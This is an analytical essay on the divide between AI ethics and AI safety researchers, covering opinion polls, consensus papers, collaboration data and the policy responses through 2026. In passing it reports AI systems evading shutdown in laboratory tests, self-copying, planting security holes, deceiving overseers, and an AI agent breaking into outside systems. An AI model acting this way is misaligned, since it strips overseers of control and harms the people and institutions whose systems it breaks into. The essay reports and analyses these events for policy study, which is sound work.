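Rethink Priorities found that 23.4% of people who disagreed with the extinction warning rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and many argued that other threats were more imminent. But the wider public does not seem to see AI ethics and AI safety as rivals. In another Rethink Priorities survey, people in every age group tended to agree that AI poses a significant danger, and they also tended to agree with a position labelled "Ethics over speculation".

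There have been fewer polls on red lines. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 and found a bipartisan majority for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, one of the Global Call organisers' examples of a red line.

### From 5% to 95%

In Hardin's launch release for the Statement on Superintelligence, Tegmark used the Future of Life Institute's accompanying poll to say that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Fortune (2025) repeated the line.

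The consultancy Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults online. The Future of Life Institute's report on the survey, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), includes the descriptions that respondents read first. According to one, superhuman AI "significantly exceed[s] the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", and many researchers believe it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description is fairly balanced, mentioning both "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", but many respondents were probably forming an opinion on the spot.

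The institute's own summary, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), supplies the 5%. Combined with the full report, it gives this breakdown for superhuman AI, where "about" marks a figure obtained by subtraction:

| View of superhuman AI | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Never develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is safe and controllable | About 34% |
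| "Ambiguous" | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes | About 11% |
| Develop it as quickly as possible | 5% |
| Everyone else | About 4% |

Tegmark's 95% counts everyone who did not choose "as quickly as possible". That includes people whose answers the pollsters called ambiguous, and the 11% or so who were content with normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo than the option the institute gave that name. People who chose normal business processes did not ask for a race, so the slogan has some basis, but not choosing an option is different from opposing it. The poll supports a figure of 64% against developing superhuman AI under present conditions, which is still a large majority.

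Another question in the same poll undermines the 5% figure. When Bryson Gillette asked separately about "unrestricted development", 39% of the people who knew least about AI supported it. That group made up 15% of the sample, so its supporters alone were almost 6% of all respondents. Support was highest, at 52%, among people who work in AI, but heavy regulation was that group's most popular approach, so some of them must have supported both.

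This affects the institute's other headline number. The 73% who supported "slow, heavily regulated" development could support other approaches as well, so the figure measures approval of heavy regulation rather than a preference for it. The same is true of the 64% who supported an immediate pause. (That this matches the 64% above seems to be a coincidence.)

### Opinion in 2026

Independent polls have since found similar unease with simpler questions. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reported that 63% held this view in February 2026. An Associated Press and NORC survey found 64%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (October 2026). Another 27% told AP-NORC that the pace was about right, compared with 19% in the Pew poll, where 16% were not sure.

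By October 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown, and loss of control was regularly in the news. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Most also said this of minimising environmental harm. One poll can't show what people would have thought without the warnings, but this one gives no sign that fear of losing control had replaced concern about jobs.

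The full title of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* adds that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it". This can be compatible with the 68% who supported a permanent ban on superintelligence in the same month, since a person can want chatbots to improve more slowly and superintelligence never to exist.

### An experiment on willingness to sign

None of this shows what would persuade an AI ethics scholar to sign an appeal. The organisers' beliefs about which wording would lose them signatures are also untested, since no known experiment has varied the wording of an appeal and measured willingness to sign in each camp.

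Hoes and Gilardi came closest, because they asked some participants whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development. But they varied the headlines rather than the petition, their participants were members of the public, and the main text of their article does not give the results.

The missing experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could find ethics and safety scholars through conference papers and randomly send each one of two versions of an appeal. One might mention only extinction, and the other might add a demand about systems already in use. With 200 replies to each version from one camp, the researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that camp's willingness to sign from 10% to 20%. If scholars replied at the same rate as they did to the two MIT students in 2023, that would take around 1,500 invitations per camp. Collecting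 real signatures would be best, because saying one would sign is easier than joining a public list that includes Sam Altman.

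## Co-authored science: consensus papers and collaboration data

Nobody has run that experiment, but researchers make a similar choice when they choose co-authors. A co-author can usually ask for changes and shares responsibility for the paper, while most people who sign an open letter first see it when the wording is final. If AI ethics and AI safety researchers often wrote papers together, the low number of ethics scholars who signed the appeals would probably have more to do with open letters themselves than with a divide between the two groups.

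### "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress"

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) a "short consensus paper". They released it just before the Bletchley Park summit, and *Science* published it in May 2024. The original title did not include the word "extreme".

Nineteen of the 25 authors are computer scientists. The other six are the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, the political scientist Qiqi Gao, and the policy researchers Lan Xue and Ashwin Acharya. None of the 25 is on the panel of twenty well-known AI ethics scholars. David Krueger and Tegan Maharaj have the clearest links to AI ethics, as both had co-written *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* for FAccT.

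The section on risks has eight paragraphs. In the first, the authors warn that advanced AI could "amplify social injustice" and that a few powerful actors could use it for mass manipulation and "pervasive surveillance". The next six explain how people might lose control of AI that acts on its own. Developers train a system with a reward that only approximates what they want, so it learns to pursue something else. It might then gain people's trust, acquire money, copy itself to servers around the world, or plant security holes in the software it writes. Companies and governments might also hand over decisions voluntarily, because human checking is expensive and their rivals have stopped doing it.

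Bengio and colleagues give no comparable account of how AI would amplify injustice, or for whom. In the last paragraph, however, they write that algorithmic discrimination is "already evident today" and that dealing with present and emerging risks is "not a question of either/or", because the two often have similar causes and solutions.

Their recommendations partly support this. They call for companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, including methods to reduce bias. They also call for governments to require whistleblower protection, incident reports, and access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. These developers would also be liable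 for harm they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented.

Advocates focused on present harms have asked for many of the same measures, but for different systems. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to focus on "the few most powerful systems" and to spare "small, predictable AI models" undue bureaucracy. That approach might let a discriminatory loan model escape scrutiny.

### The International AI Safety Report

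Governments at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Critics had objected to the summit's focus on existential risks, but the report's first editions covered much more.

Seventy-five experts contributed to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), an interim edition published in May 2024. Ninety-six contributed to the first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated the members of an advisory panel, which the OECD later joined. The British government provided staff, but the writers had full discretion over the content. They did not recommend any policies.

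All three editions so far divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Fraud and cyberattacks are malicious uses, and job losses are a systemic risk. The first two editions list both bias and loss of control as malfunctions, since in each case a system does harm that nobody intended. Many AI ethics researchers would find "malfunction" a strange word for bias, because they think a system can reproduce inequality while working as designed.

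The table gives the approximate length of four sections in pages, judging by where each one begins in the table of contents.

| Subject | Interim, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 2 | 8 | No section |
| Labour market | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Privacy | 1 | 5 | No section |
| Loss of control | 3 | 10 | 8 |

The longest section on a particular risk in the 2025 edition is about the environment, one of the main subjects of "Stochastic Parrots". That section is 11 pages long, one page longer than the section on loss of control. The edition also describes biased outputs as an established harm and loss of control as hypothetical.

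Roytburg and Miller complain that landmark reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness, and cite the 2025 edition as their example. But that edition has an eight-page section on bias, so it is a poor example. The next edition, which came out two months after their study, fits the complaint much better.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems. A footnote acknowledges that the previous edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio writes in his foreword that the change followed extensive consultation and that the report should complement other efforts, including a new UN scientific panel on AI. The report still covers some present harms, such as AI-generated sexual images of real people, and adds a seven-page section on human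 autonomy. But if separate bodies study loss of control and fairness, the people working on the two subjects have less reason to write together.

### How the report handles disagreement

The interim edition has a one-page section near the end called "Differing views". The later editions record disagreements in the main text instead. For example, Bengio reports that some experts consider loss of control within the next several years implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because the possible harm is so severe.

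The 2025 edition carries an even broader disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments involved. A contributor is therefore less committed to the report's content than a co-author of the Science paper, and arguably less than a signatory of an open letter. This makes it easier for people who disagree to work on the same document.

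### Ethics scholars among the writers and advisers

The 28 members of the writing group in 2025 included Deborah Raji, who is on the panel of twenty, Hoda Heidari, who studies fairness in machine learning, and Chinasa Okolo, who works on AI in poorer countries. Emma Strubell, another member, had produced the estimates of energy use in training language models that "Stochastic Parrots" relied on. Mantas Mazeika, who has written about catastrophic risk with Dan Hendrycks, was also a member.

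The senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson, the human rights lawyer Vidushi Marda, and Susan Leavy, who studies gender bias in AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla were among the outside organisations that reviewed drafts.

Raji, Heidari, Okolo and Strubell did not write for the 2026 edition. Atoosa Kasirzadeh joined the writing group, and Shalaleh Rismani, another co-author of the FAccT paper on agentic systems, became one of four core writers. All four advisers named above stayed. The number of ethics scholars therefore fell somewhat, but much less than the space given to their subjects.

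### Singapore and the International Dialogues

In April 2025, the Singapore government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on research priorities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how an eight-member committee wrote a draft and participants commented on it in writing and in person. Six of the committee members had also co-written the *Science* paper.

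Like the Science paper, the result is mostly about advanced general-purpose systems. It covers technical safety research and explicitly excludes policy research. Song and colleagues do call for better ways to measure harm to jobs and privacy, and they cite Raji and Abeba Birhane on testing and auditing. This use of ethics research is more faithful than the pause letter's citation of "Stochastic Parrots", because Raji and Birhane work on auditing. Neither took part, however. The best-known participant from AI ethics is Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's machine learning ethics team. She is listed as a contributor, which means she took part in the process but did not necessarily endorse every priority.

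*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which followed a second meeting, moved closer to present harms. It added societal resilience to its three existing research areas of risk assessment, development and control because misuse and malfunctions had become more common. Its priorities now include AI-generated sexual images of children and chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs. It describes the science of child safety as fairly mature, with adoption and easily removed safeguards as the main obstacles. This is close to the FAccT statement's request that policymakers deploy the tools the field already has. Chowdhury took part again, and so did Urvashi Aneja, who had signed the Global Call.

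The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between mainly Chinese and Western scientists, began in October 2023. Their conveners, Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, all co-wrote the Science paper. In Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines, one of which the Global Call later cited as a precedent. The red lines cover AI systems that copy or improve themselves without approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their developers and regulators about these abilities. None of the five concerns surveillance or discrimination, and even the one on deception protects the people overseeing a system rather than its users.

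### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI took over AI research and compressed years of progress into months. Seven of the 22 authors, including Hinton and Bengio, had also co-written the Science paper. The others include the economist Anton Korinek, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. None of the 22 was on the panel of twenty, and none is known mainly for research on fairness or discrimination.

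Alan Chan, the first author, had also led the FAccT paper on agentic systems, so the team could easily have approached ethics researchers, but it is unknown whether they did. Their main concerns are that society would have too little time to adapt, that people could lose control of AI, and that one government or company could overpower the rest. They mention the risk to jobs only briefly and do not mention discrimination.

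Chan and colleagues' worry about concentrated power overlaps with the DAIR statement, but it is mostly about rival states, companies and branches of government. In one recommendation, they do suggest that citizens and civil society should have the means to "detect, document, and contest" harmful uses of AI. A benefits claimant would need the same means to challenge an automated decision about her case.

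### Counting collaborations at conferences

Roytburg and Miller studied how often ordinary researchers collaborate, which a few famous papers can't show. They started with 102,329 papers from the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and kept those that contained any of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to check the titles and abstracts and discard papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

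They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 means a paper is purely about safety, 0 means it is purely about ethics, and anything in between is mixed. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed. Each author's score combines the scores of their papers.

Roytburg and Miller drew a network that links any two researchers who have written a paper together. Its homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1%. If people chose co-authors without regard to group, the share would be around 50% with two groups of about equal size.

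They compared the result with two null models, random versions of the network that show what chance alone would produce. The first kept all the links but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The second kept each author's number of co-authors but randomised who they were. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the random networks almost never had homophily as high as the real network's.

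### How much of the 83% comes from the method

The labels and the links both come from the same papers, so they are not independent. Two colleagues who have published only with each other have the same papers and therefore the same label, so their link counts towards homophily whether they wrote about bias or extinction. More generally, every joint paper brings its authors' scores closer together. Shuffling the labels among authors removes this effect from the random networks, so comparing the real network with them exaggerates the divide. Comparing each pair of authors only on papers they had not written together would avoid the problem.

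The 83.1% also can't mean quite what Roytburg and Miller say it does. They write that over four in five collaborations are between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". But an author whose papers contain only safety keywords can't have a co-author whose papers contain only ethics keywords, so every link between the two camps must involve at least one mixed author. Mixed authors make up 51% of the network.

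The published percentages show roughly how Roytburg and Miller classified the mixed authors. Of the links involving a safety author, 73.5% stay within safety, or about 2.8 internal links for each one that crosses to ethics. For ethics authors the share is 68.2%, or about 2.1 internal links for each crossing link. Together, that makes 4.9 internal links out of 5.9, or 83.1%, which matches the overall figure. No links remain for a third group, so Roytburg and Miller must have assigned the mixed authors to one camp or the other. They do not state the rule they used.

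The keywords are also unreliable. The ethics list includes "meaningful human control", a phrase the Global Call uses in its warning about advanced AI, and the safety list includes "AI transparency", even though transparency is part of FAccT's name. In a test on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the false positive rate was 41.3% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords. The language model was then used to remove many irrelevant papers, but which of the remaining papers counted as mixed still depended on the keywords.

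Leaving out authors with only one paper removed 78% of authors from the data. It also raised the share of mixed authors from 18% to 51%, partly because someone with more papers has more chances to use a term from the other field. The study covers only conferences, so it misses the Science paper and the International AI Safety Report, where some of the most visible collaboration took place.

### The claim about the top 5%

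In their abstract, Roytburg and Miller write that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the safety and ethics camps. Their results table covers authors instead of papers, showing how many of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher pass through the people with the most co-authors.

| Chains that pass through | Real network | Labels shuffled | Links randomised |
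| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |

With shuffled labels, the top 5% still account for 86.4% of the chains. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the network's structure, in which a few prolific people connect almost everyone, whatever their subject. The split between ethics and safety adds less than two percentage points.

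Roytburg and Miller also call the connections fragile because the figures fall when they remove the best-connected authors. Removing 100 of these authors lowered the share carried by the top 5% from 88.1% to 81.8%. But the share fell further in both sets of random networks, to 77.5% with shuffled labels and 44.2% with randomised links, so the drop is not good evidence that links between the camps are unusually fragile.

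The number of steps between authors is better evidence of separation. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author were within five steps of each other, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels made no difference. The figure for pairs of ethics authors was even lower, at 15.0%, which suggests that their own field is quite scattered. At seven steps, the gap between safety and ethics authors was no longer statistically significant.

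The two camps seem to publish mostly apart. The low share of mixed papers is simpler evidence of this than the homophily figure, though it also depends on the keywords. The study does not compare safety and ethics with any other pair of research fields, so it is unclear how unusual the separation is. Specialists in speech recognition and computer vision probably also write mostly with their own colleagues, without any dispute between the two fields.

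### Do papers cross camps more than letters?

The panel of twenty allows a rough comparison with the appeals, where the only signature found was Kate Crawford's on the Global Call.

| Text | People named | From the panel of twenty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science paper | 25 | None |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | 96 | Raji, Narayanan |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Over 100 | Narayanan |
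| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Over 100 | None |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Over 100 | None |
| Intelligence explosion paper | 22 | None |

The absence of prominent ethics scholars from a paper with 25 authors means little by itself, since such a paper leaves out almost every researcher. But the texts written by self-selected groups or at expert meetings don't seem to have drawn in these scholars any better than the letters did. The International AI Safety Report did draw them in, partly because its organisers needed specialists on bias, privacy and labour and recruited them.

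Some of those specialists had criticised the appeals or the summit. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had rejected the pause letter, yet Narayanan advised on all three editions of the report and Kapoor helped write the last two. Raji signed the civil society statement at Bletchley Park and then worked on the report that the summit had commissioned. They were evidently willing to work with people who fear extinction when they didn't have to share that fear or support a particular policy. Open letters can't easily allow for such differences, because they are usually meant to show that the signers agree on something.

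However, a report can include a chapter on social harms without ethics and safety researchers having written it together. The lists of contributors do not show who wrote which section, so a fairness researcher could have drafted the pages on bias and a safety researcher those on loss of control, with little discussion between them. The Science paper's authors shared responsibility for every paragraph, including the one on injustice, but none was a prominent scholar of injustice in AI. Narayanan, Kapoor and Kasirzadeh all contributed to the 2026 report, but it has no section on bias.

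## What governments and companies did afterwards

The appeals asked governments and companies to act, while the International AI Safety Report made no recommendations. AI companies did not pause in 2023, and no government is known to have prohibited superintelligence. By mid-October 2026, there was no sign of the agreement on red lines that signers of the Global Call wanted by the end of the year. Politicians talked about AI far more than before, though the appeals were only one possible reason.

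### Responses to the two texts of 2023

Silicon Valley "did not heed" the pause letter, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). In May 2023, well within the six-month pause the letter had requested, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Sam Altman had said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. The company probably had its own reasons to wait, since Altman criticised the letter at the same event and said OpenAI was still building on GPT-4.

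The letter had a clearer effect in the European Parliament. That April, twelve members, including the two who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, published a response. They found parts of the letter alarmist but agreed with its core message, and asked for a global summit on AI. They were already regulating AI, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, but the letter gave them an occasion to ask for more. One of the two lead members, Brando Benifei, later signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

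Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, quoted the extinction statement in her State of the Union speech that September. Its signers had only asked for the risk to be a global priority, which a politician can partly achieve with a speech. In 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). He was using "existential" more loosely than the Center for AI Safety, since inequality would not cause human extinction.

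At the General Assembly that September, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. ChatGPT was released shortly after the earlier count, and all the appeals also came between the two counts, so the increase does not show which of them mattered.

### The plan for red lines in 2026

On its website, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests steps that are more modest than the call itself. The last is either a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a ministerial statement that launches them. Even if every step had succeeded, governments would only have started to negotiate by the deadline.

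| Step the organisers suggested | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Willing countries raise red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS | More than 20 political leaders issued a non-binding statement on advanced AI in September 2026, without technical thresholds |
| The UN scientific panel publishes a brief on clear and verifiable red lines | The panel published a preliminary report in July and a brief on loss of control in September |
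| States endorse initial red lines at the India summit in February | A human rights group warned afterwards that AI governance was drifting |
| The UN Global Dialogue defines red lines in an outcome document in July | The co-chairs reported four areas of convergence, none of them red lines |
| A resolution or ministerial statement opens negotiations by the end of the year | Neither was known by mid-October |

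At the India summit, Guterres spoke about agreeing on how to test systems and measure risk, according to The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026). Governments would need such tests to enforce most red lines, but they can agree on tests without prohibiting anything. After the summit, Global Partners Digital warned of AI governance "drifting into a void" and saw red lines as a realistic way forward, as its *Drawing the Line* (2026) recounts. This suggests the summit had not produced a convincing set of red lines.

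Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chair the UN's scientific panel on AI, had both signed the Global Call, and Ressa had announced it. But their panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), has a mandate to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so it can describe a dangerous capability more easily than it can recommend a ban. Its 40 members include Hoda Heidari, a fairness researcher, and Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's safety online. The summary of the panel's first report covers sexual deepfakes, deaths linked to chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs, and AI systems that violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down.

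The General Assembly had created the panel and the Dialogue before Ressa announced the Global Call, so the Call did not bring about either. Baerbock launched the Dialogue three days after the announcement. In her speech (*Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, 2025), she discussed biased hiring, deepfake pornography and the concentration of AI in a few countries, and quoted Ressa on the importance of facts, but did not mention red lines.

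The organisers' account of their influence needs some caution too. They say they have engaged diplomats from more than twenty countries. They also list Pope Francis's support for binding international guardrails among developments since the launch, but he died five months before it.

### Red lines as a human rights demand

UN Secretary-General Guterres used the phrase "red lines" when he opened the first Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence in Geneva. The UN published his speech as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. Red lines were the second of his four priorities. He meant that AI must never "strip away dignity or entrench discrimination" and that humans must make the final decisions in justice, health care and policing. He asked for common standards and tests for the most advanced systems separately, under safety.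 The Global Call lists human rights last among its six risks and discusses loss of control the most, so Guterres gave the term almost the opposite emphasis. He also wanted international law to ban autonomous weapons, which states were already discussing.

Five civil society coalitions proposed a list that combined the concerns of both camps. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked the Dialogue's co-chairs to name specific uses of AI that warrant a prohibition or moratorium. Their examples include biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that enables lethal force, and systems that meaningfully increase the threat from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the list leaves out self-replication and self-improvement.

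The coalitions want to base their red lines on human rights law, whereas the Global Call's organisers look for limits that all states can accept. Two of the coalitions ran a session with the UN human rights office, where participants said that red lines must draw on the knowledge of affected communities, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*. The DAIR authors had asked for much the same in 2023.

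Interest in AI red lines predates the Global Call. In January 2021, about sixty civil society groups asked the European Commission to put red lines in its AI proposal, including limits on biometric surveillance. The Global Call may have made the phrase "red lines" more familiar at the UN.

In the summary published by UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs named four areas of convergence: AI's promise and risks, the gap between rich and poor countries, the need for cooperation, and the principle that human rights and the protection of children "must be considered" throughout an AI system's life. They did not take up the coalitions' list in any of these areas.

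### What governments wanted instead

Many governments cared more about getting access to AI than about restricting it. More than 1,500 written submissions came in before the Dialogue, and the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, found that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars, notes that the joint statement by the Group of 77 and China, which represents developing countries, did not mention human rights, although the EU, Australia and Uruguay did.

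In Geneva, human rights competed for attention mainly with economic development, rather than with the warnings of extinction that some feared would lead officials to neglect present harms. A government with no advanced AI industry and few data centres can reasonably worry that strict rules will keep it that way.

After the Dialogue, the UN launched a commission on AI whose members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported an open letter objecting that the commission had no members from civil society or academia. Livingstone, who sits on the scientific panel, signed it. She thought organisations working with vulnerable people would be the quickest to notice failures. The objection was much like the complaints in the 2023 letter to Rishi Sunak.

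*UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible" and therefore urged governments and companies to protect children without waiting for everyone. Child safety got further than most subjects. Guterres proposed a pledge under which companies would test systems for child safety before children can use them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists another summit's commitments on AI-generated abuse images and age-appropriate systems. These are voluntary or still to be put into law, but few governments want to argue against protecting children.

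In September, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The proposed ban resembles one of the Global Call's examples. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

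The American government was the main obstacle to anything broader. Its representative, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on best practices, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). China's ambassador supported stronger regulatory frameworks. The two countries reached a deal that month on handling AI incidents, which may help them respond but doesn't prohibit anything in advance. The next Dialogue is in May 2027, five months after the Global Call's deadline.

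### The demand to prohibit superintelligence

The known legislative proposal closest to the Statement on Superintelligence is a bill from progressive lawmakers that Data for Progress polled Americans about in September 2026. The bill goes further than the statement because its ban would be permanent, while the statement's prohibition could end. No legislature is known to have passed the bill or anything similar.

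Donald Trump took the opposite view at the General Assembly that month. Using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, he said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The most advanced American companies could therefore expect little White House pressure to stop.

Altman moved closer to part of the demand when he told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. The statement's first condition is similar, but requires broad scientific consensus rather than evidence that a company might judge for itself. Altman also said that "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions. The pause letter, which counted Altman among its targets, had made nearly the same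 point about "unelected tech leaders".

In its October 2025 newsletter, the Future of Life Institute reported its new statement together with two California laws: SB 53, which includes whistleblower protection, and SB 243, which requires chatbots to remind minors that they are not talking to a real person. California's legislature had passed both laws before the institute released the statement, so they were not results of it.

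### The successor letters of 2026

The Future of Life Institute changed its approach most clearly with the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. The institute's summary contrasts AI that replaces people and concentrates power in "unaccountable institutions" with AI that supports human dignity and communities. This framing suits trade unions much better than a question about "nonhuman minds", and several American unions endorsed the declaration, along with conservatives and progressives.

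The institute had evidently learned more about how to gain unions' support, although unions may also have become more willing to give it as AI spread through workplaces. The declaration did less to bring in AI ethics scholars. None of its best-known supporters is a fairness researcher, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which endorsed it, is a campaign group that had already worked with people from both AI ethics and AI safety.

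Also in early 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter backing Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Supporting either limit doesn't require a view on superintelligence, and the surveillance limit fits AI ethics research well. But the letter came from company staff, so outside scholars and unions had no obvious way to join. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* mentions the letter as a sign that red lines are possible, but doesn't claim to have inspired it.

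"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter on being able to slow AI development, also came from inside the industry and had more than 1,100 signers at launch. Unions and AI ethics scholars do not appear to have helped organise it. Its signers had a different advantage, because companies have more reason to listen to their own researchers, who may leave for a competitor if ignored, than to professors.

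### The pauses of August and September 2026

Two months after that letter, Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown by leading companies and governments. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reported that Altman and Elon Musk had also said AI development needed to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the idea, and Trump called the threat of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023, but Altman had rejected it.

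By then OpenAI had paused some of its work. In August it announced a two-week halt to part of its training, according to Axios, and the Associated Press reported a further pause in September. These pauses are the closest any leading company is known to have come to meeting the 2023 demand, but they followed a series of security incidents, including the July attack on Hugging Face. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

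The incidents explain the timing much better than the pause letter does. OpenAI kept training more capable models for three years after the letter, then paused within weeks of an attack by its own agents. It also had commercial reasons to stop, since a company whose software breaks into other people's computers may face lawsuits and lose customers.

The appeals could still have mattered indirectly. Years of public argument had made a pause a familiar proposal, and employees who had just signed a letter about slowing down may have found it easier to press for a pause. But "Pacing the Frontier" came out in the same month as the attack on Hugging Face, so we can't separate the letter's effect from the attack's by timing alone. Minutes of the companies' internal discussions, or interviews with the managers who made the decisions, would be better evidence.

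The pauses also fell well short of what the 2023 signers asked for. The signers wanted every key developer to stop for at least six months, in a way outsiders could verify. OpenAI stopped only its own work and decided for itself when it was safe to resume.
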